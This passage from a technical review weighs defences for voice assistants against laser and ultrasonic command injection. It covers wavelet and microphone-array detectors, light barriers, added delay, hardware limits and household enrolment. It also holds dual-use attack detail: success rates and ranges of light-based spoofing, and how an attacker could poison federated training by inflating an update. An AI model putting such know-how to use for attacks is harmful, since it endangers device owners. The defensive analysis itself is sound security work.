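Another kind of detector looks for traces that light leaves in a single channel, so the number of microphones the light reaches matters less. Ali, Khuttan and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks*, found that injected commands had stronger low frequencies, weaker high frequencies and no echo from the room. Their software splits the sound into frequency bands with a wavelet transform, a method that repeatedly separates the slow part of a signal from the fast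 part. For each band it calculates three numbers:

- the variance, which measures how widely the values spread
- the skewness, which measures how lopsided they are
- the kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur

A support vector machine then classifies the recording. Nineteen people each spoke five sentences to a Google smart speaker, and the team injected recordings of the same sentences by laser, giving 190 samples. The detector was 98 percent accurate on a random split and made no mistakes on people outside the training data.

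The second test contained only 50 recordings, ten from each of five new speakers. A perfect score on 50 recordings is still compatible with a true error rate of about 6 percent. Accuracy fell to 80 percent when the software judged separate one-second windows, even when each window contained only spoken or only injected sound.

Two standard sets of audio features matched the wavelet method on new speakers, so the difference was easy to detect with this equipment. But the study used only one type of speaker and one laser, and the classifier may have learned that laser's flaws. A better laser, or a recording adjusted to compensate for the missing high frequencies, could remove some of the traces. Ali and colleagues report early signs that added background noise does not hide the traces, but they were still collecting data.

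Such a detector might also have to run on the device. Shi and colleagues argue that the signal a cloud service receives contains too little information to tell injected speech from real speech. Shi presented the attack again in *Cross-Medium Injection* at a 2025 security conference and still called for new countermeasures.

### Keeping the light out

A manufacturer can try to keep light from reaching the microphone instead of detecting injected commands. The design Shi and colleagues propose has an L-shaped channel that lets sound bend around the corner but blocks a direct beam of light. Dark walls inside the channel absorb reflected light, and a colour filter covers the microphone's membrane.

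They tested some of these ideas separately. Some phones already have an L-shaped channel, and the attack still worked on them. To test the filter, the team put 12 coloured plastic plates between a blue laser and the target. Six blocked the attack, five let it through, and a yellow one sometimes let it through.

The plates that blocked it generally let little blue light pass, so they might not stop a laser of another colour. Shi and colleagues therefore also suggest a black filter. It would have to block infrared too, since they carried out the attack with invisible infrared light, and some plastics that look black let infrared through, such as the window on a television remote control. The test also did not measure how well a microphone picks up sound through such a filter, and the team reports no test of the complete design.

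A barrier may even create the sound it is supposed to prevent. Material that absorbs light of changing brightness warms and cools slightly, which makes it expand and contract and sends a pressure wave into the air. This is the photoacoustic effect, which Shi and colleagues consider the main cause of laser injection. They give the pressure as

*P* = *β* · *ν* · *H* · ∂*I*/∂*t*

where *β* is how much the material expands when heated, *ν* how strongly it absorbs the light, *H* the amount of light at that point, and ∂*I*/∂*t* how fast the brightness changes. In one test, a microphone module produced more sound when part of the beam hit its plastic case than when all of it hit the metal plate of the sensor.

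The walls should absorb light so that it does not reach the membrane, but in the formula, stronger absorption also increases *ν* and therefore the sound the walls produce. The material would also need to expand very little when heated. A black plastic chosen only for its colour could make the walls produce more sound.

According to the project's website, Light Commands, an attacker can increase the laser's power to make up for the light a cover absorbs, or possibly burn a hole through the cover. Sugawara and colleagues expected the thick fabric of a HomePod to stop the attack, but Shi and colleagues report attacking the first HomePod. Yang also points out that a light shield does not stop commands injected by electromagnetic waves.

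Unlike a detector, a barrier never rejects a genuine command, provided the microphone still picks up speech well. Even an imperfect barrier forces the attacker to use more power.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement between sensors supports a command only if genuine commands produce it more often than attacks do. The strength of this evidence is

P(agreement | genuine command) / P(agreement | attack)

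Suppose a device's microphones agree for 98 percent of genuine commands and 1 percent of attacks that use a single beam. Agreement is then 98 times as likely for a genuine command as for an attack, which is strong evidence that the command is genuine. Now suppose one attack in ten reaches every microphone and produces agreement as often as a real voice. Agreement then occurs in 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.7 percent of attacks, and the ratio drops to about 9. If all attacks work this way, the ratio is 1 and agreement is not evidence that a command is genuine.

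Agreement between sensors is evidence only if deceiving all of them consistently is harder for the attacker than deceiving one. Adding a seventh microphone to a ring of six helps if the attacker has to aim at it separately and match its signal to the others, but it helps much less if a wide beam already covers the whole device.

By this standard, comparing microphones is still worthwhile, since it stops the easier single-beam attack and forces the attacker to come closer or aim more carefully. In *From One Form of Energy to Another*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly expect the comparison to make attacks harder but not to stop someone who can reach all the microphones.

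Their main result concerns another pair of checks that can share a weakness, one that listens to a voice and one that uses sonar to look for movement. Sonar checks such as Speaker-Sonar and VoiceGesture record echoes with the device's microphones, so light that imitates a voice might also imitate a moving person.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues used light to deceive two systems that recognise hand gestures from sound and one that measures breathing. Their attacks succeeded 96.1 percent of the time on average, at distances of up to 50 metres. They made the breathing monitor report breathing from a person who was not there, at a rate that typically differed by about 0.3 breaths per minute from the one they had chosen.

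The attack was not tried on Speaker-Sonar, which also calculates an echo's direction from eight microphones and would be harder to fool. An attack on VoiceGesture would require a particular user's pattern of lip and jaw movements. But measuring movement does not by itself make either system an independent check against laser injection.

A neural network trained to recognise the injected signals did little to help. It scored a random injected sample as more suspicious than a random genuine one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

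### Checks with a different weak point

A more independent check uses a sensor that the light on the microphones does not affect. The table describes the extra work an attacker would face with several such checks. Its entries are inferences from how the checks work, not results from tests with several beams.

| Additional check | What the attacker would also have to do |
|---|---|
| Vibration sensor on the user's skin | Make the sensor vibrate in step with the command |
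| User's phone recording the same command | Inject the command into the phone too, and fake its location |
| Camera watching the user's lips | Show the camera a mouth forming the words |
| Light sensor near the microphones | Keep the light away from the sensor |
| Random question before a risky command | Learn the question and inject the right answer |

The vibration sensor seems particularly strong because a silent user produces no speech vibrations for the injected command to match. But it may share a weakness with microphones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues suggest that light could also disturb accelerometers, which contain similar tiny moving parts, but they did not test this. An attacker would have to hit a small sensor on a moving person while aiming at the smart speaker, and clothing or hair might cover the sensor completely.

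Sugawara and colleagues proposed the random question because an attacker outside a closed window may not be able to hear it. Unlike the other checks, this one relies on the attacker's lack of information. It fails if the attacker can eavesdrop on the room, and it would soon annoy someone who only wants to turn on a lamp. A manufacturer could limit it to purchases and door locks, or use it only after a faster check flags a command as suspicious.

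A light sensor would be the most direct addition for detecting laser injection. While investigating the cause of laser injection, Shi and colleagues pointed the same laser at a microphone and at a photodiode, a component that turns light into an electric current. Both responded, although their signals differed. A smart speaker could check for light whose brightness changes in step with the command it just received. Sunlight would not change this way, and lamps on mains electricity mostly flicker at a steady rate.

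The light sensor's position would matter, because a narrow beam aimed at a microphone opening could miss a photodiode a centimetre away. Placing a photodiode inside each opening would solve this but make the microphones more expensive. An attacker who widens the beam to make the microphones agree would be more likely to set off the light sensor, because the beam would probably reach it too.

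## How much delay the checks add

Every extra sensor or detector needs time to reach a decision, and the user may have to wait for it. Ahmed and colleagues, who developed the single-microphone check Void, asked speech recognition engineers at a large company how long that wait could be. The engineers wanted it close to zero and typically ruled out anything that added 100 milliseconds (ms) or more. This limit was one company's design rule in 2020, not a measurement of what users notice, but it is a rough standard for comparing the checks.

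How long a check takes and how long the user waits for it are different things. If *C* is the time from the end of the command until the check finishes, and *R* is the time until the assistant could otherwise respond, then

added delay = max(0, *C* − *R*)

Suppose an assistant could respond 300 ms after the user stops speaking. A check that finishes at 250 ms adds no delay, and one that finishes at 380 ms adds 80 ms.

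Four things can make *C* longer: collecting enough sound, computing, waiting for a probe or a second device, and sending data over a network. Covers such as MetaGuardian add none of these delays because they block an attack without a decision step.

### Collecting enough sound

A check that needs only the beginning of a command can work while the user is still talking. If it needs the first *w* seconds of a command that lasts *L* seconds, and then computes for *T* seconds, it finishes at

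*C* = *w* + *T* − *L*

VoShield uses the first second of audio, and Yang and colleagues report a computing time of about 0.24 seconds. For a two-second command, *C* is −0.76 seconds, so the check finishes before the user stops speaking. For a half-second command such as "stop", VoShield would have to either use a shorter clip or wait for the rest of the second, which would make *C* 0.74 seconds.

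Zhang and colleagues tested how much sound EarArray, their ultrasound detector, needs by trying windows from 0.05 to 2.25 seconds. Accuracy rose with window length and stayed above 99 percent for windows of 0.4 seconds or longer. A very short window may contain only part of a speech sound, so background noise affects the measured power more.

In another comparison in the same study, however, the longer window did worse. EarArray gave a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine command 99 percent of the time with 0.4-second windows and 96 percent of the time with 0.6-second windows.

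With 0.4-second windows that overlap by 0.13 seconds, EarArray has its first result after 0.4 seconds and a new one every 0.27 seconds, or six during a two-second command. If each window had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, refusing a command after any alarm would reject 5.9 percent of genuine commands. Refusing only when two of the first three windows raise an alarm would reject about 0.03 percent, and the decision would come after 0.94 seconds, before the command ends. Real windows share the same voice and room, so their false alarms would not be independent and the benefit would be smaller.

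A live version of EarArray would also need a different way to remove silences. The tested version discards stretches whose power falls below a threshold calculated from the loudest and quietest parts of the recording, which can't be identified until the command is over. A live version could instead use the loudest and quietest parts so far. Zhang and colleagues reported no processing time, so EarArray's computing delay is unknown.

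Void and ArrayID analyse the whole command, but they could do much of the work before it ends. Void adds up the power at each frequency over the recording, and software can update these sums as the sound arrives. ArrayID divides the command into 20 time slots, whose length depends on when the user stops speaking, but it could calculate the spectrograms during the command and group them into slots afterwards.

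ArrayID may not need long commands either. LiveArray, which uses nearly the same features, was more than 98.7 percent accurate at every command length Meng and colleagues compared, starting at two words, with no noticeable trend. This suggests that a decision based on the first few words might work, although cutting a long command short is a different test.

Assistants also commonly wait for a short silence before treating a command as finished. A check could use this time by starting its final calculation at the first sign of silence and discarding the result if the user continues speaking.

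### What the researchers timed

The table lists measured computing times for the checks and for two other single-channel replay detectors that Ahmed and colleagues ran for comparison with Void. The machines and tasks differ, so the table is not a ranking of the systems by speed.

| System | Time | Hardware | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 35 ms | Server with two Xeon E5 processors and a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card | Features and classification for one recording |
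| Void with a second small classifier | About 60 ms | Same server | Both classifiers, one after the other |
| Baseline from a 2017 replay detection competition | 62 ms | Same server | Features and classification for one recording |
| Neural network from the competition's best entry | 270 ms | Same server | Features and classification for one recording |
| ArrayID, six channels | 120 ms | Desktop with an Intel i7-7700T processor | Average for one recording |
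| ArrayID, eight channels | 380 ms | Same desktop processor | Average for one recording |
| LiveArray, six and eight channels | 120 and 380 ms | Same desktop processor | Average for one recording |
| VoShield, four channels | About 240 ms | Laptop | One command, of which it uses the first second |
| Li, Shi and colleagues' detector | 36.5 and 23.3 ms | Graphics card | Processing in batches of 16 |
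| Speaker-Sonar | 0.13 ms | Raspberry Pi 3b | One frame of 85 ms of sound |

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that only Void met all the engineers' requirements. The competition baseline took 62 ms, which met the delay requirement, but its error rate was about twice Void's and it was too large.

Meng and colleagues kept ArrayID's neural network small for speed. It needs only about 9,000 multiplications per command, which a desktop processor can do in far less than a millisecond. Nearly all of the 120 ms must therefore be spent turning the sound into features.

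Processing eight channels took 380 ms, which is surprisingly long given that six took 120 ms. If time grew in proportion to the number of channels, eight would take 160 ms. The two arrays were different development boards, so something other than the number of channels may explain the gap. ArrayID was about equally accurate with four, six and eight microphones, so a device with eight could use every other one and probably save much of the time.

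LiveArray's times are identical to ArrayID's, on the same processor, so they are probably the same measurement. Meng and colleagues suggested running ArrayID on a company's servers, which should be faster than their desktop, but LiveArray makes its decisions in the home. If a smart speaker's processor took five times as long as the desktop, LiveArray's check would take 0.6 seconds with six channels and 1.9 seconds with eight. More efficient code could reduce this delay.

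The times from Li, Shi and colleagues don't show how long one command would wait either. A graphics card is efficient because it can process many recordings at once, and here it processed 16. If 36.5 ms is the time for the whole batch, that is 2.3 ms per recording, but every user still waits 36.5 ms. If it is the average per recording, the batch takes 584 ms, and every user waits that long. A home speaker has no other commands to fill the batch, and usually no such graphics card. A server has the card and enough commands, but has to collect them first. If 20 arrive per second, the first command in each batch waits about 0.75 seconds for the other 15.

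A busy server can also cause delay without batches. The engineers told Ahmed and colleagues that one graphics card might have to handle 100 or more voice sessions at once. Suppose 100 sessions each produce a command every five seconds, or 20 commands per second in total, and the server checks them one at a time. If each check takes 35 ms, the server is busy 70 percent of the time. If commands arrive at random, the standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of 41 ms before a check starts, which brings the average total delay to 76 ms. If each check takes 270 ms, the same traffic would need at least six such servers.

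The processing times reported for Speaker-Sonar look too short to be right. Lee and colleagues report 0.015 ms for preparing a frame, 0.11 ms for finding directions and 0.0003 ms for comparing them. Each frame contains 4,096 samples from each of eight microphones. The Raspberry Pi's processor runs at 1.2 GHz, so its four cores complete about 72,000 clock cycles in 0.015 ms, or roughly two per sample. Calculating a spectrum takes far more. The times may cover only part of the job, or the unit may be wrong. If the times were in seconds, the total would be about 130 ms, although finding directions would then take longer than the 43 ms between frames.

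### The time a wrong refusal costs

A check adds delay through its computing time and through false rejections, because users have to repeat commands that the assistant wrongly refuses. If hearing the refusal and repeating the command takes four seconds, and the second attempt always works, false rejections add an average delay per genuine command of four seconds times the false rejection rate.

| Check and test | False rejection rate | Average time lost per command |
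|---|---|---|
| ArrayID, its designers' recordings | 0.39% | 16 ms |
| VoShield, its designers' recordings | 1.6% | 64 ms |
| Speaker-Sonar, 11 users in a living room | 4–10% | 160–400 ms |
| Li, Shi and colleagues' detector, new environment | 21.8% | 872 ms |

In an unfamiliar room, wrongly refused commands could therefore add far more delay than computing does. Users also don't experience the average delay, because most commands go through at once and a few take four seconds longer.

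A slower check can save time overall if it is more accurate. Adding the second small classifier to Void raised the computing time from 35 to about 60 ms and lowered the equal error rate on the public recordings from 11.6 to 8.7 percent. At the corresponding thresholds, the share of genuine commands that need repeating would fall by 2.9 percentage points, saving an average of 116 ms per command for 25 ms of extra computing. The competition's neural network would take more time overall than Void. Even at its published error rate of 7.4 percent, it would save an average of 168 ms through fewer repeats but add 235 ms of computing.

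Yang and colleagues consider repeated attempts acceptable for financial commands because people already expect to confirm these, though few would expect to confirm a command to turn on a lamp.

### Waiting for other devices and the network

A check that compares two recordings can't finish before both have arrived. *Wearable Technology Brings Security to Alexa and Siri* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2018), a summary of the VAuth project, describes a wearable that stays idle, taking no accelerometer readings, until it receives a trigger. This saves power, but the sensor has to wake up quickly. VAuth deletes speech that has no matching vibration, so if the user says the wake word and continues without a pause, a slow start could cause it to delete the first words of the command.

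Speech recognition also has to wait while VAuth, the system Feng and colleagues designed, deletes the unmatched speech. If the recogniser worked on the full recording in the meantime, it might transcribe an attacker's words along with the user's, and would have to start again with the cleaned version. VAuth therefore can't simply run alongside recognition, as a check that only accepts or refuses a command can.

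The two-microphone system 2MA compares one-second digests from two devices. If a command ends just after a new second begins, the devices may have to wait almost another second to complete the last digest, unless they also accept shorter pieces. SyncNet, the lip-matching network, shifts the sound by up to a second in either direction, so to check the end of a command, it would have to wait for another second of sound. A live version could shorten this wait by searching a narrower range.

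Speaker-Sonar avoids a similar wait by probing the room all the time. It works out the user's direction from four frames, which Lee and colleagues put at about 340 ms, but it normally does this before the command arrives. If the sonar started only after the wake word, it would have to collect these frames while the user was speaking. An echo from a person two metres away returns in only about 12 ms.

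The network delay for array checks depends mainly on how much data the device sends. At 48,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, one channel produces 0.77 megabits per second and six produce 4.6. If a home can upload 3 megabits per second, one channel arrives as fast as the user speaks. Six channels of a three-second command take 4.6 seconds to send, so the last of the sound arrives 1.6 seconds after the user has finished.

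Compression would help, but it might remove the small differences between channels that the check relies on. The device could instead calculate ArrayID's features itself and send only those, about 100 numbers that fit in a single network packet. But calculating them is nearly all of the work, so the faster server would then save little time.

### How long the assistant takes anyway

In 2021, Li, Shi and colleagues compared their detector's speed with that of speech recognition, which took about 600 ms. If recognition takes that long, every check in the table above that processes one recording can run alongside it without adding delay, at least on the hardware its designers used.

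Newer assistants may leave less time for checks. A recogniser that transcribes while the user speaks has little left to do when the user stops, and a speech-to-speech model responds to sound with sound, without producing a transcript first. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that the model responded to speech in 320 ms on average and 232 ms at minimum. OpenAI's earlier voice mode, which used separate models for transcription, text and speech, took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds on average, depending on the text model.

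If an assistant responded in 320 ms, ArrayID's eight-channel check would add 60 ms of delay, rising to 148 ms if the assistant responded in 232 ms. The six-channel version would still add none. People in ordinary conversation typically leave gaps of about 200 ms between turns, so an assistant that tried to match this pace would give a check only a third of the time that Li, Shi and colleagues allowed.

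The extra time is probably more noticeable when the assistant otherwise responds quickly. An extra 60 ms makes a 320 ms response about a fifth longer, but would go unnoticed in a five-second response. Users would most easily notice a slow check on common smart-home commands, which Google has recently made faster.

The time available for checks also depends on the request. Ordering groceries involves a language model and a shop's systems, which probably takes much longer than any of the array checks. Turning on a lamp or unlocking a door takes only a single short instruction, so the assistant may be ready to act almost at once, even though mistakenly unlocking a door would be serious.

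### One command, three arrangements

Suppose someone says "unlock the front door", and the assistant could respond 300 ms after the last word. A slow check might take 380 ms, as ArrayID did for eight channels, and a fast one 35 ms, as Void did on its server. Both checks start when the user stops speaking.

If the slow check runs before recognition, the assistant responds after 380 + 300 = 680 ms, so the added delay is 380 ms. The delay could be longer in practice, because a recogniser that normally works while the user speaks would have to process the whole command afterwards. Running the check first keeps rejected sound from reaching the recogniser, which matters if the recogniser runs on a company's server and the household doesn't want sound from its television sent there.

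If the slow check runs alongside recognition, the assistant responds when the later of the two finishes, after 380 ms. The added delay drops to 80 ms. The assistant now runs recognition on every attack, but it must not act on the result until the check has passed.

In the third arrangement, the fast check examines every command and passes only suspicious ones to the slow check. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the times of the two checks and *p* is the share of commands that need both, then

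expected checking time = *T*₁ + *p* · *T*₂

If every command gets a 35 ms check and one in ten also needs a 380 ms check, the checks take an average of 35 + 0.1 × 380 = 73 ms per command. They add this much delay only if recognition waits for them. If recognition takes 300 ms and runs at the same time as the checks, nine commands in ten have no added delay, and the other one is delayed by 35 + 380 − 300 = 115 ms.

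| Arrangement | Added delay, most commands | Added delay, suspicious commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow check before recognition | 380 ms | 380 ms | 380 ms |
| Slow check alongside recognition | 80 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Fast check, then slow if needed, before recognition | 35 ms | 415 ms | 73 ms |
| Fast check, then slow if needed, alongside recognition | 0 ms | 115 ms | 11.5 ms |

Since attacks are rare, *p* is almost entirely the share of genuine commands that the fast check flags as suspicious. A fast check that makes more mistakes in an unfamiliar room therefore also slows the whole arrangement. The expected checking time would be about 36 ms at Void's equal error rate of 0.3 percent on its designers' recordings, and 79 ms at its rate of 11.6 percent on the public collection.

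Saving time this way weakens security, because an attack that passes the fast check never reaches the slow one. The arrangement therefore follows the lenient rule, under which fooling one check is enough. In the example with the public collection, 11.6 percent of attacks would get through however good the slow check was.

Under the strict rule, where the assistant refuses a command that fails either check, running the fast check first hardly reduces the delay for genuine users. The assistant can refuse a command as soon as it fails the fast check, but it has to run the slow check on every command that passes. Nearly all genuine commands pass, so *p* is close to 1 for them.

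A manufacturer could use two thresholds instead. The fast check would accept commands with very low suspicion scores, refuse those with very high ones and send the rest to the slow check. Moving the lower threshold down lets fewer attacks skip the slow check but makes more users wait for it.

The slow check could also be a question to the user. If asking and answering takes six seconds and the assistant asks about one command in ten, the formula gives an average delay of 635 ms with the same fast check. If it asks about only one in 100, the average falls to 95 ms.

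Yang and colleagues suggest identifying the speaker first so that VoShield can use a model trained on that person, which raised average accuracy from 98.2 to 98.9 percent. The 240 ms is for the liveness check alone, so identifying the speaker may add to the delay. The assistant could instead run the general model first and switch to the personal one only when the result is uncertain.

### Holding back only risky actions

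An assistant can turn on a lamp immediately but wait for the check before unlocking a door. For users too far away for Speaker-Sonar, Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that the assistant carry out harmless commands anyway and use the result of the check only for monitoring.

Checking only sensitive commands would add no delay to most commands. In Lee and colleagues' survey of 411 smart speaker owners, Google Home users gave an average of about six commands a day and Alexa users about seven. Only 13.7 percent of the Google Home users and 10.6 percent of the Alexa users gave sensitive commands daily. These shares may have grown since the 2020 survey, as assistants have gained more access to shops, messages and accounts.

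The assistant has to interpret a command before it can classify it as risky. If it starts the check only then, the user waits the full 380 ms in the example above. If it starts checking every command without waiting to interpret it, and waits for the result only if the command is risky, the delay for the door command falls to 80 ms, but the device also has to check the lamp command. Checking only risky commands might be better for a speaker with a slow processor, since a third of a second is short compared with the time it takes to walk to a door.

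It would be safer to judge a request's risk by the action it triggers than by its words, because a harmless-sounding phrase such as "movie night" could start a routine that also opens the garage. The assistant could let the language model interpret the request, but hold back the final instruction to the door, shop or messaging service until the check has passed.

While the check runs, the assistant can do anything that is easy to undo, such as filling a shopping basket or drafting a message. It can also start its reply. A reply such as "OK, I'll unlock the front door" takes more than a second to say, longer than any of the single-recording times in the table of measurements. If the check flags the command during the sentence, the assistant can ask for confirmation on a phone instead of unlocking the door. Starting the reply early doesn't work if the attacker wants the reply itself, as when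 someone outside an open window asks the assistant to read out the latest messages.

### When the alarm comes too late

If the assistant acts before the check finishes, the alarm is useful only for harm that can still be prevented or undone. The table gives some invented examples.

| Action | What a late alarm could still do | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | Turn them back on | A moment of darkness |
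| Order groceries | Cancel the order before the shop packs it | Costs after that point |
| Unlock the front door | Lock it again | The entry of someone who was waiting outside |
| Send a message | Delete it, if the service allows this | Its contents, if the recipient has read them |
| Read messages aloud | Stop in the middle | What the attacker has already heard |

The length of the delay matters a great deal for some of these actions. If an alarm comes half a second after the assistant unlocks a door, the system can probably lock it again before anyone turns the handle. After ten seconds, relocking the door might trap an intruder inside with the family. For a grocery order, even an alarm several minutes later may prevent the whole loss.

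Late alarms can also help against the next attack. When Speaker-Sonar rejects a command, it emails the user the time, the words and the direction the sound came from, and gives an alert in the room if the user is there. An email about a command that has already gone through could contain the same details. If the sound came from the direction of the television, the household could unplug the television before the attacker tried again. But most alarms would be false, so a list the user can check might be better than an email each time.

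The assistant can use an alarm that arrives after it has carried out a request, without telling anyone. For example, a slow check might flag a request to turn down the volume after the volume has already changed. The change itself does little harm, but an attacker might lower the volume so that nobody hears the assistant confirm a purchase. The assistant could respond by requiring confirmation for purchases and door-lock commands over the next few minutes. A check that takes several seconds would be fast enough for this, provided it finishes before the attacker's next command.

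## What the checks demand in hardware, access and user effort

Even a check that adds no delay may need microphones in places where the product has none, or several minutes of recordings from everyone in the household. It also needs the separate microphone channels, which manufacturers rarely share.

### Where the microphones sit

EarArray detects ultrasound by the acoustic shadow that a device casts, so both prototypes had microphones on several faces. The phone-sized one had them on the top, back and bottom. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three microphones facing different directions.

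They also listed 11 phones and five smart speakers of the time. All the phones had microphones in a three-dimensional layout, although two had only two microphones. Each speaker had two to seven microphones, all in one plane on the top.

A flat-topped speaker has nothing between its microphones to block sound from across the room. If the microphones span 7 cm and the source is a metre away, distance alone makes a voice about 0.6 dB louder at the nearest microphone than at the farthest. For an injected command, the microphone's squaring of the signal doubles this difference to 1.2 dB, which ordinary variation between two microphones could still hide. The shape of the ultrasonic beam might increase the difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a flat array. They measured their 99 percent accuracy on a layout that none of the smart speakers on their list had.

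Newer speakers don't seem to be moving towards that layout, and some have fewer microphones. A teardown on the element14 Community site shows an early Echo Dot with six microphones around the edge and one in the centre. The 2020 model has four, all on the top, according to *Echo Dot 4th Gen Smart Speaker Teardown*. Google lists three for its 2026 Home Speaker but does not give their positions. Amazon calls the array in the Echo Dot Max, announced in 2025, its best yet but does not say how many microphones it has.

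The table compares what each check had available in its tests with what two of these products offer. The last two columns are inferences, since nobody has published a test of these checks on either product.

| Check | Microphones in the tests | 2020 Echo Dot (four on top) | 2026 Google Home Speaker (three, positions unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | One | Enough | Enough |
| ArrayID | Flat rings of four, six and eight | Enough if they form an even ring | Enough in theory if they form an even ring |
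| VoShield | Ring of four | Enough if they form a ring | Fewer pairs to compare |
| EarArray | Five on a cylinder, three on a phone-shaped block | Probably too flat | Enough only if they face different ways |

ArrayID is the easiest of the array checks to fit into existing designs, because it needs only a few microphones evenly spaced in a ring. Size shouldn't be an obstacle either. The rings on the development boards in the ArrayID tests were about 9.4 and 10.8 cm across, close to the 10.7 cm diameter Google gives for the Home Speaker.

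EarArray would cost a manufacturer more than a flat microphone array. A flat array can sit on a single circuit board under the top cover, while microphones around the side need their own openings, seals and wiring. The manufacturer would bear this expense for a defence that works only against ultrasound.

### Why researchers used development boards

The owner of a smart speaker can't record its separate microphone channels. Meng and colleagues write that users get only the transcribed text, because of privacy and commercial concerns. Phones give only slightly more access. At the time of the EarArray study, the iPhone XS could record stereo sound only in videos, and Android apps could record at most two channels.

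The ArrayID team therefore used development boards, and argued that the results would apply to commercial speakers of similar size. But even at the same size, a commercial speaker has a case, often a fabric cover, and a loudspeaker that may be playing music a few centimetres from the microphones. Its software may also adjust the volume of each channel automatically, which could interfere with a check that compares the channels' signal strengths.

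Closed channels hinder defence research much more than attack research. A team can show that an ultrasonic or laser attack works by buying the product and seeing whether it carries out the command, as researchers have done with dozens of models. Showing that an array check works on the same product requires recordings that only the manufacturer can make, so there are few published results for these checks on shipped products. An outside company also couldn't sell ArrayID as an app for an Echo, even if it worked perfectly.

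Manufacturers could ease this without opening every customer's device. They could release a research version of a speaker that records all channels, or play public recordings such as the ReMASC collection to their own products and publish the error rates.

The patent application *Multi-Microphone Human Talker Detection* claims a related method that tracks phase differences between microphones over time and uses their variation to estimate how much a sound source moves. A person moves slightly while talking, but a loudspeaker on a shelf stays still. The application is not evidence that any product uses the method.

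### Teaching the detector a household's voices

EarArray and the vibration check VAuth need no recordings from their users. ArrayID needs them because it is much less accurate for people outside its training data. Meng and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the amount of training data, and later repeated the test with LiveArray, the version of ArrayID that trains without collecting everyone's recordings in one place.

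| Genuine commands per person | Speaking time | ArrayID accuracy | ArrayID equal error rate | LiveArray accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 min 33 s | 99.14% | 0.96% | 97.21% |
| 103 | 5 min 9 s | 99.47% | 0.55% | 97.16% |
| 155 | 7 min 45 s | 99.63% | 0.43% | 97.25% |
| 263 | 13 min 9 s | 99.84% | 0.17% | 99.16% |

The speaking times are exactly three seconds per command, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. If a person needs another three seconds to read each prompt, 51 commands take about five minutes and 263 take about 26 minutes. A family of four would spend about 20 minutes on the 51-command version. The team also assumed a silent room.

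The training data also included replays of the same people's commands, which households would not want to produce. When the ArrayID team left a person's replays out of the training data, the system still caught nearly all attacks using that person's voice. But this test counted only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the system would reject the person's genuine commands.

Enrolment may also not last. The team checked one adult participant 24 and 48 hours later and found accuracy above 98 percent, but this is very little evidence about longer periods or other users. They acknowledge that a change in mood or manner of speaking could alter the features. A cold might do the same, and a child's voice changes over the years.

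Meng and colleagues suggest that the smart speaker could enrol people during normal use by saving the features of each command, then updating its classifier while idle. They acknowledge that attackers could poison this automatic training by feeding the system examples that teach it the wrong thing.

Automatic training is risky because nobody labels which commands were genuine, so the speaker would probably have to use its own decisions as labels. If it accepts a replay by mistake, it stores the replay as an example of a live voice and becomes more likely to accept the next one from the same loudspeaker. A resident whose commands are often refused would have them stored as attacks, and the system would then refuse that resident more often. The speaker could avoid much of this by learning only from commands that the user has confirmed on a phone, but that brings back some of the effort that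 automatic training was meant to save.

### Training without sharing recordings

In LiveArray's federated learning, the server combines the changes from all the homes in repeated rounds:

*G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ + Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · *W*ₖ

Here *G*ₜ is the shared network after round *t*, *W*ₖ is the change that home *k* sends back, *n*ₖ is the number of training samples in that home, and *n* is the total. The tests used 20 rounds.

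Uploading the model takes little bandwidth. LiveArray's network has about 9,000 parameters, or 36 kilobytes at four bytes each, so a home uploads roughly 0.7 megabytes over all 20 rounds. The uncompressed audio of one three-second command from six microphones would take 1.7 megabytes.

Training this way takes much longer, however. Meng and colleagues report up to 3 hours and 10 minutes, compared with under 8 minutes for the centralised version. A smart speaker could do this overnight without disturbing anyone. The drop in accuracy for very small groups is a more serious drawback. Accuracy was still above 95 percent with ten groups of two people, but much lower when each person was a separate group. The team attributes this to differences in voices and playback devices between groups, which pull the shared network in different directions.

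Federated learning also lets poisoning affect more homes, because a change in one home alters the network in all the others. If 20 homes have equal amounts of data, the formula gives each change a weight of one twentieth. An attacker who controls one device can cancel that weight by multiplying the device's change by 20, or raise the weight by overstating its number of samples. The server can limit the size of each change, but it can't inspect the recordings behind it, because the design is meant to keep them private.

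### Memory, processing and power

LiveArray's network takes up 36 KB, so it would fit on almost any device. The detector that Li, Shi and colleagues built to catch several kinds of machine-made sound takes up 479 MB, about 13,000 times as much. It would fill nearly half of the 1 GB of memory in Google's Home Speaker. A smaller version takes up 18 to 40 MB, or 2 to 4 percent of that memory, but is somewhat less accurate. Only the smaller version is realistic for a speaker that also has to recognise the wake word and play music.

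LiveArray ran on a desktop computer limited to 750 MB of memory to imitate a smart speaker. But the test used the desktop's fast processor, and on a speaker with 1 GB of memory, other software may not leave 750 MB free.

ArrayID may be slower than the 120 and 380 ms first reported for it. The same study's breakdown of computing times lists those figures as the time for testing alone, and extracting the features takes another 0.61 seconds with six channels and 0.76 with eight. If the two steps run one after the other, the check needs 0.73 seconds with six channels or 1.14 with eight on a desktop. The delays calculated from 120 or 380 ms would then be too short, unless the device extracts most of the features while the user is still speaking.

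Newer speakers have chips that could speed up these checks. The Home Speaker's processor includes a neural-network unit, and Amazon's 2025 Echo devices have an AI accelerator. However, these speed up the neural network more than the feature extraction, which takes most of ArrayID's time.

The EarArray, ArrayID and LiveArray papers do not report their systems' power use, so only a rough estimate is possible. If a check made the processor draw an extra 3 watts for 0.8 seconds, 20 times a day, it would use 48 joules a day, or about 0.013 watt-hours, which is negligible for a device plugged into the wall.

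Constant probing uses more energy because it never stops. If playing and analysing a tone takes only 0.1 watts, it uses 2.4 watt-hours a day, about 180 times as much. That is negligible on a household electricity bill but roughly a sixth of a typical phone's battery capacity. For defences that run on phones, such as SUAD's constant 18 kHz disturbance, power could matter more than computing time.

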